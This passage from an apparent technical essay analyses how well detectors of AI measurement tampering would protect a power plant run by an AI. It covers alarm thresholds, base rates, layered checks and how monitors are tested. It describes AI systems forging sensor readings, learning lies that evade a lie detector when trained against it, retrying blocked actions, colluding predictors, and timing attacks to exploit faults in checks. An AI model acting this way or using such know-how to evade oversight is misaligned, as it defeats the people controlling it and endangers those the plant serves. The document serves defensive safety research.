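In all of these tests, the bad examples stay the same whatever the detector does. Suppose there are 100 ways to fake the plant's readings and a detector catches 95 of them. On a fixed dataset that contains each method equally often, it would catch 95% of the fakes. But if the company rewards the AI for commands that pass the detector, training will favour the other five methods, and soon the detector will miss nearly every fake. Roger and colleagues did not train a model against their detectors, but recommended that later work train a policy with an incentive to avoid detection. Keenan and colleagues came closer by training a model to hide its backdoor from detectors based on activations, but not from their own.

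Using a real policy could also make detection easier. An AI that forges four readings has to understand how to forge them, so a predictor built from that AI might represent the tampering more clearly than a small model reading someone else's program does. The fixed datasets cannot show which effect is larger.

The largest language model in these tests had about 8 billion parameters. The evidence on whether larger models give better results is mixed. Codegen gave better results than the smaller Pythia models, but it was also trained on more code. Llama gave worse results than the slightly smaller Mistral. Keenan and colleagues left the effect of model size to future work.

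No experiment included a catastrophic action. Every stolen diamond counts equally in the AUROC, so the score doesn't measure whether a detector does better or worse on the most harmful fakes. The training data also contained far more examples of conflicting readings than a power company's records would. Each version of the vault dataset had 3,000 programs with such readings, whereas the plant may have no record of a botched attempt to hide a cooling failure.

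## Setting the alarm threshold

A tampering detector scores each action, and the company has to decide how low a score must be to raise an alarm. AUROC is not enough to set this threshold because it compares fakes and real successes one pair at a time, while the detector at the plant has to pick out a single fake from about a million harmless actions.

### From AUROC to misses and false alarms

Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of fakes at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose one detector scores 90% of fakes below every harmless action and cannot distinguish the other 10% from harmless actions. Another gives every fake the same score, and 5% of harmless actions score lower. Both have an AUROC of 0.95, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the first catches 90% of the fakes and the second catches none.

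Converting an AUROC into a miss rate therefore requires an assumption about the scores. A common one is that harmless actions and tampering each produce a bell curve (a normal distribution) and that the two curves have the same spread. If *d* is the distance between their centres in standard deviations, then

AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2)

share of tampering caught = Φ(*d* − *z*)

Here *z* is how many standard deviations the threshold lies below the centre of the harmless curve. Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *x* standard deviations above its centre.

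For an AUROC of 0.95, *d* is 2.33, so the centre of the tampering curve is 2.33 standard deviations below the centre of the harmless curve. Only 1% of harmless scores fall that far below their centre. A threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate therefore sits at the centre of the tampering curve, and the detector catches half of the tampering.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a year at the plant | Tampering caught, AUROC 0.95 | Tampering caught, AUROC 0.985 |
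|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 85% | 96% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 50% | 77% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 22% | 49% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8% | 26% |

An AUROC of 0.985 is about the best current result. The evidence probe reached it on the vault programs in 2025, and Keenan and colleagues reached similar values on planted backdoors. But a company using such a detector would miss about half of all tampering if it could handle only 1,000 false alarms a year. To catch 99% with that many false alarms, it would need an AUROC of about 0.99994.

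The few real detectors with suitable figures do slightly worse than the formula predicts. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a probe to recognize a chatbot's lies. Its AUROC was 0.993, so the formula predicts that it would catch 65% of lies at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, but it caught about half. The probe that McKenzie and colleagues used for most of their experiments had an average AUROC above 0.95 on development data, which would predict a catch rate of at least 50% at a 1% false-alarm rate. Their best probe caught 43% at that rate on test data.

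### Compared with a random sample

Although these numbers look poor, using the detector is still better than reviewing actions at random. Engineers who review a random 1% of the plant's actions will see any given dangerous command 1% of the time. They will see it far more often if they spend the same hours on the 1% that the detector scores as most suspicious.

| Detector's AUROC | Chance that the dangerous command is in the most suspicious 1% |
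|---|---|
| 0.5 (guessing) | 1% |
| 0.6 | 2.5% |
| 0.8 | 13% |
| 0.95 | 50% |
| 0.985 | 77% |

Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.6 more than doubles the value of the engineers' time. A weak detector can therefore be useful, as long as its AUROC is above 0.5 for the tampering that matters.

Cundy and Gleave made a similar comparison for 120,000 chatbot answers, of which 10% were lies. With 18,000 careful reviews, random checking would find 15% of the lies. If reviewers instead spent 3,000 of those reviews finding 300 examples of lies to train a probe, and used the probe to choose the rest, they would find 80%. The power company could not copy this procedure, because if one action in a million is tampering, finding 300 examples would take 300 million reviews.

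A detector must be much better to be worth relying on than to be worth installing. Moving from random review to a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 makes the company fifty times as likely to look at the cooling command in time, which is a good reason to install the detector in a plant that an AI already runs. But the chance that the command runs without anyone looking at it falls only from 99% to 50%, so the detector is a poor reason to put an AI in charge of a plant.

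### Why almost every alarm is false

If one of the plant's million actions is tampering, a detector that catches half of all tampering at a 1% false-alarm rate will raise about 10,000 false alarms and have a 50% chance of catching the tampering. On average, only about one alarm in 20,000 will be real.

People tend to overlook how much an event's rarity affects the chance that an alarm is real, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied this idea to computer security in a 2000 paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson imagined a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised about one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, that share would fall only to 58%. But with 100 false alarms a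 day, at most about 2% of its alarms would be real, even if it caught every intrusion.

Axelsson worried that the person receiving the alarms would learn to ignore them, even if there were few enough to investigate. There were no experiments on this in computer security at the time, so Axelsson turned to research on operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

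A recent experiment supports the worry. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users to approve many of its commands one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers reviewed such requests, one of which the researchers had replaced with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and testers may care less about a practice environment than about their own systems. Still, if the plant's engineers were no more attentive than the testers, a detector that flagged half of all tampering would lead them to stop only about 7% of it.

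The company can measure this problem as the study did, by mixing invented dangerous commands in with the flagged ones, making sure they can never run, and counting how many the engineers stop.

Alarms can be worth reviewing even when very few are real, because a disaster can cost so much more than a review. Suppose that losing the plant would cost $1 billion, that a review costs $5 and always detects tampering, and that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of one cooling command during the year. The average action then carries an expected loss of $1, so reviewing every action would cost more than it saves, but it is worth reviewing any action whose score makes tampering at least five times as likely as average. With an AUROC of 0.95, that means flagging about 32,000 actions and catching 68% of tampering, although fewer than one alarm in 40 million would be real. If the chance of a cooling command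 were 1 in 100, it would be worth flagging about 190,000 actions, which would catch 93%. The best threshold therefore depends heavily on how likely the AI is to attempt something terrible, which is the number the company knows least about.

### A second check on flagged actions

If flagged actions go through a second, more expensive check before they reach the engineers, the company can loosen the detector's threshold without adding to the engineers' work.

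Suppose the company can handle 1,000 false alarms a year. At that limit, the detector alone, with an AUROC of 0.95, would catch 22% of tampering. If the company instead set the detector to flag 10% of all actions, it would catch 85% of tampering but also flag about 100,000 harmless actions. Suppose a second check on the flagged actions catches 90% of the tampering among them, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Adding it would reduce the false alarms to 1,000 and still catch 77% of all tampering.

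This calculation assumes that the second check is as accurate on flagged actions as on others. If it uses the same evidence as the detector, it may flag the same harmless actions. At the plant, the second check could run the command in a simulator connected to a copy of the real control software, which would provide evidence the detector did not have.

In an early version of the two-stage system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a small model passed about 10% of conversations to a second model that cost three times as much to run. The small model accounted for about 77% of the total cost because it processed every conversation. The final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic. At that rate, it would flag about 500 actions a year at the plant.

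The automated check in Claude Code also has two stages. In the first, a model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the same model considers the action again and reasons before it answers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
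| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but misses also rise. This is unavoidable because the second stage checks only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can cancel alarms but not add them. The miss rates come from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate for both stages together could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. At the plant, the second stage would cut false alarms from 85,000 a year to 4,000. That workload is manageable, but if one action in a million is tampering, only about one alarm in 4,800 would be real.

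### Choosing a threshold without labels

So far the company has been choosing from a table of miss rates. In practice it would not have one, because it does not know which past actions were tampering. Roger and colleagues tried to estimate the miss rate from the scores alone, in three steps:

1. Collect the detector's scores for examples whose readings all look good, without labels.
2. Fit two bell curves to the scores. Assume that the lower curve consists of fake positives and the upper curve of real ones.
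3. Set the threshold so that 5% of the lower curve lies above it. Those are the fakes that the detector is expected to miss.

On the vault programs, thresholds chosen this way missed 3.8% of fakes with the evidence probe and 3.5% with dirtiness probing, both slightly below the 5% target.

The low miss rates probably came with many false alarms. Under the equal-spread assumption, the two detectors, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.91, would have to flag roughly 38% and 47% of real positives to reach such low miss rates. False-alarm rates that high may be acceptable when choosing which examples to leave out of training, but at the plant they would hold back around 400,000 harmless commands a year.

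The method also needs enough fakes to form a curve. In the training data, fakes made up a fifth of the untrusted vault programs with good readings. A single fake among a million actions would not form a curve. With an AUROC of 0.95, about 10,000 harmless actions would score lower than a typical fake, so it would not stand out. The fitting procedure would still return two curves, but the lower one might represent commands from a cold week or an unusual turbine. The company's threshold would then miss 5% of those commands and an unknown share of tampering. Roger and colleagues warn of a milder version of this problem, in which real-world data contains several clusters of real or fake positives.

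Setting the false-alarm rate is much easier. Since nearly all actions are harmless, the company can sort last year's million scores and place the threshold just above the lowest 1,000. This gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% without any labels, as long as next year's actions resemble last year's. But this method needs a lot of data. Cundy and Gleave had only about 300 examples to set their threshold, and found that they would need thousands to make fine distinctions at such low false-alarm rates. By the 3/*n* rule, a threshold that produces no false alarms on 300 harmless examples could still have a false-alarm rate of 1%.

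The company would still not know the miss rate, but it could estimate it by staging tampering in a test installation. Catching 300 out of 300 attempts would suggest a miss rate below 1%, but only for attempts like those it had staged.

### What an alarm should trigger

The mildest response is to hold a command until an engineer has reviewed it. A false alarm then takes ten minutes of an engineer's time and delays the command. But some commands cannot wait, such as one that starts the backup pumps when the main pumps fail. The company would need a conventional safety system to handle those emergencies without waiting for the AI or the detector.

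Claude Code instead responds to an alarm by blocking the action, telling the agent why, and asking it to find a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, a person takes over. False alarms cause little disruption under this approach, because the agent usually finds another way. It suits an agent that has made an honest mistake or gone further than its user wanted, which are the cases Anthropic designed the check for.

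Letting the AI retry after a block suits tampering less well, because every retry is another chance to get past the detector. If a check catches 83% of attempts and its misses are independent, an AI allowed three attempts has a 43% chance of getting at least one through. The plant should therefore not let the AI revise a command flagged for tampering until an engineer has looked at it. Anthropic cautions that its check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

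Shutting the AI down is the most drastic response, and doing it automatically at every alarm would be impractical. To limit false shutdowns to one a year, the company would have to set the threshold so strictly that a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch less than 1% of tampering, and one with an AUROC of 0.985 about 5%. So it makes more sense to hold commands for review at a loose threshold and shut the AI down only when the review confirms tampering.

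Once the company confirms that an AI has attempted a disaster, it should shut the AI down permanently rather than just block the command. Suppose an AI would try to cause ten disasters over its lifetime, and the detector has a 50% chance of catching each attempt. If the company only blocks the commands it catches, the chance of at least one disaster is 99.9%. If it permanently shuts the AI down after the first confirmed attempt, the chance is 50%.

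### Training against the detector

The company could also use alarms to train the AI, by giving flagged actions a low reward. If the AI tampers 10,000 times a year and the detector catches half, the company has 5,000 chances to discourage it. False alarms matter less in training, since losing the reward for a harmless action does little damage. Roger and colleagues suggest that filtering out a fixed share of examples, those that look most suspicious, might be enough. With a detector whose AUROC was 0.95, filtering out the most suspicious 10% could catch 85% of tampering.

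The AI may learn to tamper without triggering the alarm instead of learning not to tamper. Cundy and Gleave tested for a similar problem using a lie detector. They built a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one, and simulated reviewers who gave 2 points to an undetected lie, 1 point to a truthful answer, and −1 to a detected lie. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the resulting preferences.

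If the detector catches a share *h* of lies, the average lie earns 2 − 3*h* points, which is more than the truth earns only if *h* is below one third. A model that could not tell which lies the detector would catch should therefore have become honest if *h* was above one third.

But when the model learned by trying out its own answers, it lied more than 85% of the time once the detector's catch rate fell below roughly 70%. With a detector that caught 57% of lies, 93% of the trained model's answers were lies, even though the average lie would have earned only 0.29 points. Nearly all of them got past the detector because the model had learned which lies would succeed. With a detector that caught 95%, only 8% of the model's answers were lies.

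Models that learned from a fixed set of answers, with no chance to experiment, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic catch rates. Penalizing a model for moving too far from an honest earlier version also reduced lying. At a catch rate of about 70%, lies were rare with a strong penalty, while about 90% of answers were undetected lies with a weak one. Cundy and Gleave also cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, in which training a model against a monitor that read its reasoning changed that reasoning so that it no longer triggered the monitor.

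The 70% figure comes from one dataset, one set of rewards and small models, and the misbehaviour was lying rather than tampering, so it is not a general limit. It is still a concern for the power company, because a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only 50% at a 1% false-alarm rate. A looser threshold would raise the catch rate, but it could backfire if nobody reviews the flagged actions. In a preliminary test where the detector's verdict was final, lying became more common again at the highest catch rates, when false alarms were frequent. The researchers suspect that the model learned more about how the detector worked from the false alarms.

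Training also does little directly to prevent the cooling command, because it cannot penalize an action the AI has never tried. The AI may generalize from the smaller cheats that training penalized, but it could learn either "don't tamper" or "don't tamper in ways that set off the alarm".

Many of the evasive models' lies scored below the alarm level but well above truthful answers, so a more sensitive threshold could have caught them, with more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether a model has adapted to the first one. The power company could likewise train against one detector and use another only to hold commands. The second would help only if it made different mistakes from the first, but the activation-based detectors that Johnston and colleagues compared made nearly the same mistakes.

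## Showing that the detector works on the attempts that matter

Suppose the company stages 1,000 cases of tampering in a test installation. In 980 of them, the AI uses petty tricks to make the plant look more efficient, and in the other 20 it stops the cooling. A detector that catches only the 980 petty tricks has a miss rate of just 2%, but it misses every attempt that could destroy the plant.

The company therefore needs to know the miss rate on catastrophic attempts alone:

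chance of disaster = chance of a catastrophic attempt × chance that such an attempt gets through

If the chance of one such attempt during the year is 1 in 1,000, a detector that misses 2% of catastrophic attempts would reduce the risk of disaster to 1 in 50,000. The detector in the example leaves the risk at 1 in 1,000.

An attempt can get through if the predictor forecasts good readings for a command that would produce bad ones, if the detector passes forged readings, or if an engineer dismisses the alarm. If the system flags 98% of catastrophic attempts and the engineers uphold 90% of those alarms, about 12% of the attempts get through.

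### Why failures might coincide with attempts

Roger and colleagues worried that prediction or detection might fail just when the AI tries to take over, for example because the predictor and the policy collude. The detector would then add little protection. A predictor that is very accurate on average could still be wrong about the cooling command.

Collusion is possible partly because the same model may both choose actions and forecast measurements. In the set-up that Roger and colleagues sketched, a single language model has a separate set of outputs for each task. If training has left that model with a tendency to cause harm in some rare situation, the same weights will produce the forecast in that situation. The company could copy the policy and train the copy only to predict, but the copy would start with the same tendency, and ordinary plant records might never expose it.

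Failures can also coincide when the policy proposes the update without any bad intention, because the model has not worked out what the 20,000 settings do together. The predictor may still forecast good readings because nearly all updates lead to them, and there will then be no sign of tampering for the detector to find.

The 2023 experiments had no policy, so they could not show how likely either problem is. Roger and colleagues thought countermeasures might exist but were not sure these would work.

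### Using a different model as the predictor

The most direct countermeasure is to train the predictor separately, starting from a model that shares no weights with the policy. A harmful tendency in one is then less likely to appear in the other. But both models would still probably have learned from much of the same public text, and both would learn about the plant from records that contain no catastrophe.

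The company could go further and choose a weaker model that it has better reason to trust, perhaps one too limited to plan a deception. But such a model may also be unable to recognize a complicated forgery. It would then do well on commands like the original cooling script and badly on commands like the 20,000 settings, which are the main reason the company wants a detector.

Roger and colleagues suggested a way to use weaker models despite this. The company would train a series of increasingly capable predictors and compare their forecasts of a reading that varies continuously, such as coolant temperature. For the cooling script, small models might predict only that the pumps will stop, and so forecast a rising temperature. Once the models were capable enough to account for the replayed data as well, their forecasts would suddenly return to normal. For an honest command, forecasts should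 change more gradually as the models improve, so a sudden jump would be a sign of tampering.

This idea is untested and could both raise false alarms and miss real tampering. Every small model might predict disaster from an honest but ingenious way of cooling the plant, while a large model predicts no harm. A forgery that even the largest model fails to detect would cause no jump.

The same paper also suggests combining several of the best detectors, some examining the policy's own model and some examining smaller ones. The control system could then hold back any command that at least one of them flags. This would cause more false alarms, and the more often the detectors miss the same attempts, the fewer additional attempts it would catch.

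### How much a second detector helps

If two detectors each miss 10% of attempts and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1% of attempts. If half of their misses coincide, both will miss 5%, so adding the second detector halves the miss rate instead of cutting it by a factor of ten.

Two detectors can miss the same attempts even if nothing connects them, because some attempts are harder to catch than others. Suppose both detectors always catch the easiest 80% of attempts, and each independently has a 50% chance of missing each of the remaining 20%. Each detector then misses 10% of all attempts. Both miss a quarter of the hard attempts, which is 5% of all attempts.

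Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula, which comes from earlier work on software reliability:

chance that both fail = *p*A × *p*B + Cov(*θ*A, *θ*B)

Here *p*A and *p*B are the two average failure rates, and *θ*A and *θ*B are the chances that each system fails on a particular case. The covariance term is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both. It can also be negative, for example if one detector is weak only on forged video and the other only on forged temperatures, in which case they may never fail together. This is the argument for choosing detectors that work in different ways instead of training one kind of detector several times.

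The classic evidence against assuming independence comes from a test of ordinary software in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities worked separately to write the same program from one specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and each student's program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference version.

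Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, compared with about 126 if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults the researchers found occurred in more than one program. Several students, for example, forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. This fault caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. The students made the same mistakes because they found the same parts of the problem difficult, not because they had copied from each other.

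The published failure counts show that a second program was very useful. An average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while an average pair failed together on about 13. That is about 36 times as many joint failures as there would be if the programs failed independently, but it is still a more than fiftyfold improvement on a single program. Knight and Leveson concluded only that people could not calculate a system's reliability by multiplying failure rates, not that multiple versions were useless. They also cautioned that their result might not apply to other programs.

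Detectors could easily have more in common than the students' programs did, as Johnston and colleagues' comparison of activation-based detectors shows. Cost is a weaker obstacle than it was in 1986. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program again because language models write them so cheaply. But extra versions add little if they come from the same model and contain the same mistakes.

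The company can measure how much the two detectors' misses overlap by running both on the same staged attempts, but this becomes impractical at very low failure rates. Suppose each detector misses 1 attempt in 1,000, and the company wants to show that together they miss only one in a million. It would need millions of attempts to observe enough joint misses to check that the misses are independent. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates for software on which lives depend. They also did not think that arguments from judgement were strong enough to replace experiments.

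### Adding a simple check that may never fail

A complicated detector may be better paired with a check simple enough to have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby developed the theory for this after one of them worked on the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The reactor has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody could plausibly claim that this software was free of faults, so the system's target was to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and does much less, so engineers might be able to argue that its design has no faults.

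Littlewood and Rushby show that in this case multiplication is legitimate:

chance that both fail ≤ *p*A × *p*B

The first number, *p*A, is still the chance that the complicated system fails on a random demand. But *p*B is now the chance that the simple system contains any fault at all. The argument has three steps:

1. If the simple system has no fault, it works on every demand, so the pair cannot fail.
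2. If it has a fault, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever the complicated system does.
3. Whether the simple system has a fault is the same for every demand. Learning that today's demand was too hard for the complicated system therefore gives no information about it.

The third step fails for two learned detectors. If one misses an attempt, that attempt was probably hard to detect, so the other is more likely to miss it too.

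At the plant, the simple check could be a switch that cuts off the fuel when coolant flow falls below a fixed level, wired to its own flow sensor. Suppose the detector misses 10% of cooling attempts, and engineers put the chance of a design fault in the switch at 1%. The bound is then 0.1%, compared with 5% for the two overlapping detectors. The switch also doesn't need to forecast anything, because the plant can survive a short time without cooling.

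The calculation leaves out causes that could defeat both checks. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for these, making the total *C* + *p*A × *p*B, and suggest 1 in 100,000 as a plausible and cautious value of *C* for a well-designed system. Shared sensors are one such cause. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 accident in which an Airbus A330's software processed faulty sensor data badly. The plant's routine that fills gaps with old values is a fault of the same type. If the switch received its flow reading through that routine, the update with 20,000 settings would disable the switch and fool the operators at the same time.

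The company also has to estimate *p*B by judgement rather than from a measured frequency. Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* extends the theory to assessors who are unsure of both numbers.

An AI that plans its attempts weakens the bound further, because the formula assumes that demands arrive at random. If the AI found a fault in the switch, it could wait until it could exploit that fault with a command that the detector would also miss. The company could no longer multiply by 10%. But a switch with no fault would still work, so the chance of a disaster through loss of cooling could not exceed the 1% chance that the switch has a fault, plus the small allowance for shared causes.

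Simple checks protect only against dangers that engineers can describe in advance. No switch of this kind would stop the AI from copying itself to a server abroad. The company should use simple checks for the worst harms it can specify, and treat the tampering detector as protection against the rest.

### How many tests the company needs

To estimate the detector's miss rate, the company has to test it on tampering attempts. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 attempts without a miss give a 95% upper bound of 1% on the miss rate. A single miss in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

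How low the bound needs to be depends on how likely the AI is to attempt a catastrophe. Suppose the company will accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing the plant in any year.

| Chance of one catastrophic attempt in the year | Highest acceptable miss rate | Attempts needed without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 300 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.01% | 30,000 |

The last row concerns the limits of testing. Littlewood and Rushby think testing can feasibly demonstrate failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000, provided that the test cases occur with the same probabilities as in real use and the testers can reliably tell success from failure. British assessors often refuse to credit any system with a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, whatever the calculated rate, because some doubt about the basic assumptions always remains.

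The attempts also have to be independent, and it is easy to overcount them. Suppose engineers invent ten ways to forge the readings and write 300 variations of each. If the detector catches either all the variations of a method or none, the 3,000 attempts amount to only ten independent tests. Catching all ten is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%.

Each bound applies only to the detector that the company tested. If the company retrains the detector to catch a missed attempt, changes the alarm threshold, or replaces the predictor, it has to restart the count with new attempts.

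Tests of a reactor's protection system have a great advantage over tests of a tampering detector, because engineers know roughly how often pipes leak and pumps fail, and these failures aren't deliberately timed for when the protection is weakest. An AI might time its tampering that way, and it could use only the methods that the detector misses.

### Whether staged attempts resemble real ones

A company has to stage tampering attempts because it cannot wait for 300 real ones. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind examine the closely related problem of how to test a detector of strategic deception, in which an AI deliberately causes a false belief to achieve something. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive, for three reasons.

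Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A stick insect fools predators without planning to, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will think. Researchers can train a model to lie whenever a certain phrase appears, but the model may only be responding to the phrase. A detector that recognizes this reflex might not recognize planned deception, and vice versa.

A model may also be playing a role. In one test from a published honesty benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it was a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. It lied as expected, but it also described its own rigid posture and calm face, as if writing a story. When the researchers asked the model who had probably written such instructions, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, a guess it rarely made about instructions from real users.

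Finally, the instructions may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and had great difficulty persuading it otherwise. If the model believes this, saying "I am Qwen" is a mistake rather than a lie.

Tampering is easier to label than deception. The company can check whether the pumps in the test installation stopped while the readings stayed good, without knowing what the AI believed or intended. The AI's intentions may also have less effect on the detector. If a separate predictor receives only the command and the state of the plant, it will produce the same activations for the same command, whether the AI wrote it as an exercise or in earnest.

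That advantage shrinks if the predictor shares a model with the policy, or also reads the conversation that led to the command. The detector might then learn to recognize that an engineer asked for a forgery, a cue that would appear in every test but not in a real attempt. The company can check for this by having the AI produce similar forgeries on request, after training that rewards good readings however the AI obtains them, and, if possible, without any prompting. If the detector's miss rate varies widely across these conditions, none of the measured rates is a reliable estimate of how often it would miss a real attempt.

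Even with correct labels, staged commands may differ in kind from the tampering the detector needs to catch. Engineers will stage the forgeries they can think of, and an AI ordered to tamper may choose the most obvious method. Smith and colleagues illustrate a deeper version of this problem with chess. A program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without any internal component that represents them. Similarly, forging a temperature reading and bribing a technician are both tampering, but a predictor may have no common way of processing them. Training a detector on the first would then give us no reason to expect it to recognize the second.

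They considered several ways around the labelling problem and found each incomplete. Researchers could use a model's written reasoning to identify deception, but they would then label any deceptive plan the model didn't write down as honest. They could also study misbehaviour they didn't stage, but its causes are often unclear. METR's coding agents, for example, cheated unprompted, but none of them was attempting a catastrophe.

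Smith and colleagues say that nobody can currently test whether detectors trained on simple cases will work on serious ones, though they do not predict that the detectors will fail. This testing problem is slightly less severe for tampering, where the main uncertainty is whether an AI acting on its own would forge readings in the same ways as in the tests.

### Searching for misses

Random testing is a slow way to find rare failures, so researchers have developed methods that look for them directly. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied simulated agents, including a humanoid that had to stay upright. After training, a typical agent fell about once in 110,000 random trials. A tester who ran 10,000 trials would probably have seen no falls.

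Their method learns from weaker versions of the same agent:

1. During training, record the starting position of each trial and whether the agent fell. Early versions fall often, so there are plenty of examples.
2. Train a model to predict the chance of a fall from the starting position and the stage of training.
3. Generate many starting positions, pick the one with the highest predicted chance of a fall, and run the finished agent from there.
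4. Repeat until it falls.

In the median case, this method found a fall after 33 trials, about 3,100 times faster than random testing. In a driving simulator, it found crashes about 198 times faster. The company could similarly record which staged attempts got past early versions of its detector, then concentrate its tests of the final version on attempts like those. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the finished system's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

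People can also search for examples that a detector misses. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), another Redwood Research project, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which someone gets injured. Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier would miss, and the researchers added these to its training data. Over three rounds, they also used automatic paraphrases and a tool that suggested which words to change.

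This training raised the time contractors needed to find a new miss with the tool from 13 to 26 minutes. On ordinary test data, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after the training, so random testing could not detect the improvement. A miss rate below 0.1% also did not mean that failures were hard to find. This comparison is loose, because the researchers measured the miss rate at a much stricter threshold than the one contractors had to beat during training. At the strict threshold, the classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless passages.

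A power company could likewise report how many hours skilled attackers need to get a forgery past its detector. But that number would depend on the attackers' skill, and an AI that is better at forgery than they are may need far less time.

Work from 2025 and 2026 automates more of the search. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts of rare behaviour to decide how to divide computing time among several attacking models. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts techniques from statistical physics and computational chemistry to estimate how often rare outputs occur and to study what they look like.

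Many of these methods use *importance sampling*, which makes failures artificially common and then gives each one less weight to correct for it. Angell and colleagues apply the same principle with their deliberately unsafe models.

The correction can go badly wrong if the search misses one way of failing. Suppose an AI forges sensor data once in 1,000,000 commands and bribes technicians nine times in 1,000,000. A search model forges data in 10% of its samples but bribes no more often than the original. In 1,000 samples, it will produce about 100 forgeries and almost certainly no bribes. The estimate will be about 1 in 1,000,000, a tenth of the true rate, yet it will look well supported because it rests on 100 examples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. Angell and colleagues reduce it by mixing the unsafe model with the original, which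 keeps every output of the original possible. Some of those outputs can still be too rare to appear in the samples.

Other methods don't use a separate unsafe model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers from the original model, pause at intervals, and allocate more of the remaining samples to the partial answers that seem likely to end in failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) searches a model's internal activations instead of its outputs.

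For the plant, such methods could help with both parts of the risk. The company could run them on the policy to estimate how often it attempts something catastrophic, and on the policy and detector together to look for attempts the detector misses. In both cases it would need the test installation to establish what really happened, because a search that relied on the detector's verdict would treat every missed attempt as harmless. If a search finds nothing, that is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough.

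### What a developer would have to show

Before a company relies on a tampering detector to prevent disasters, its developer should be able to show the following:

1. **A target.** The developer set the highest acceptable miss rate before testing, using a pessimistic estimate of how often the AI will attempt a catastrophe.
2. **Results for catastrophic attempts.** The miss rate covers attempts that would do unacceptable harm, separately from petty tampering, and counts failures by the predictor, the detector and the engineers who review alarms.
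3. **Enough independent tests.** The number of different methods of tampering supports the claimed bound, and the tests used the final detector at its working threshold.
4. **Unfamiliar methods.** The detector catches whole families of tampering that were absent from its training, including some that other people devised.
5. **Direct inspection.** Testers established the true outcome by examining the test installation, without relying on readings that the AI could have forged.
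6. **Realistic staging.** The miss rate stays about the same whether the AI tampers on request, because of training, or unprompted.
7. **Separation from the policy.** The predictor does not share the policy's weights, or the developer has strong evidence that its errors do not coincide with harmful attempts.
8. **Measured overlap.** If the safety case relies on several detectors, the developer has counted how often they miss the same attempts.
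9. **A serious search.** Skilled people and capable models have tried to get attempts past the whole system, and the developer reports their access, their time and every miss they found.
10. **A simple backup.** For each disaster that engineers can specify in advance, there is a check with its own sensors that the AI cannot alter.
11. **A rule for retesting.** The developer repeats the relevant tests whenever the policy, predictor, detector or measurements change.
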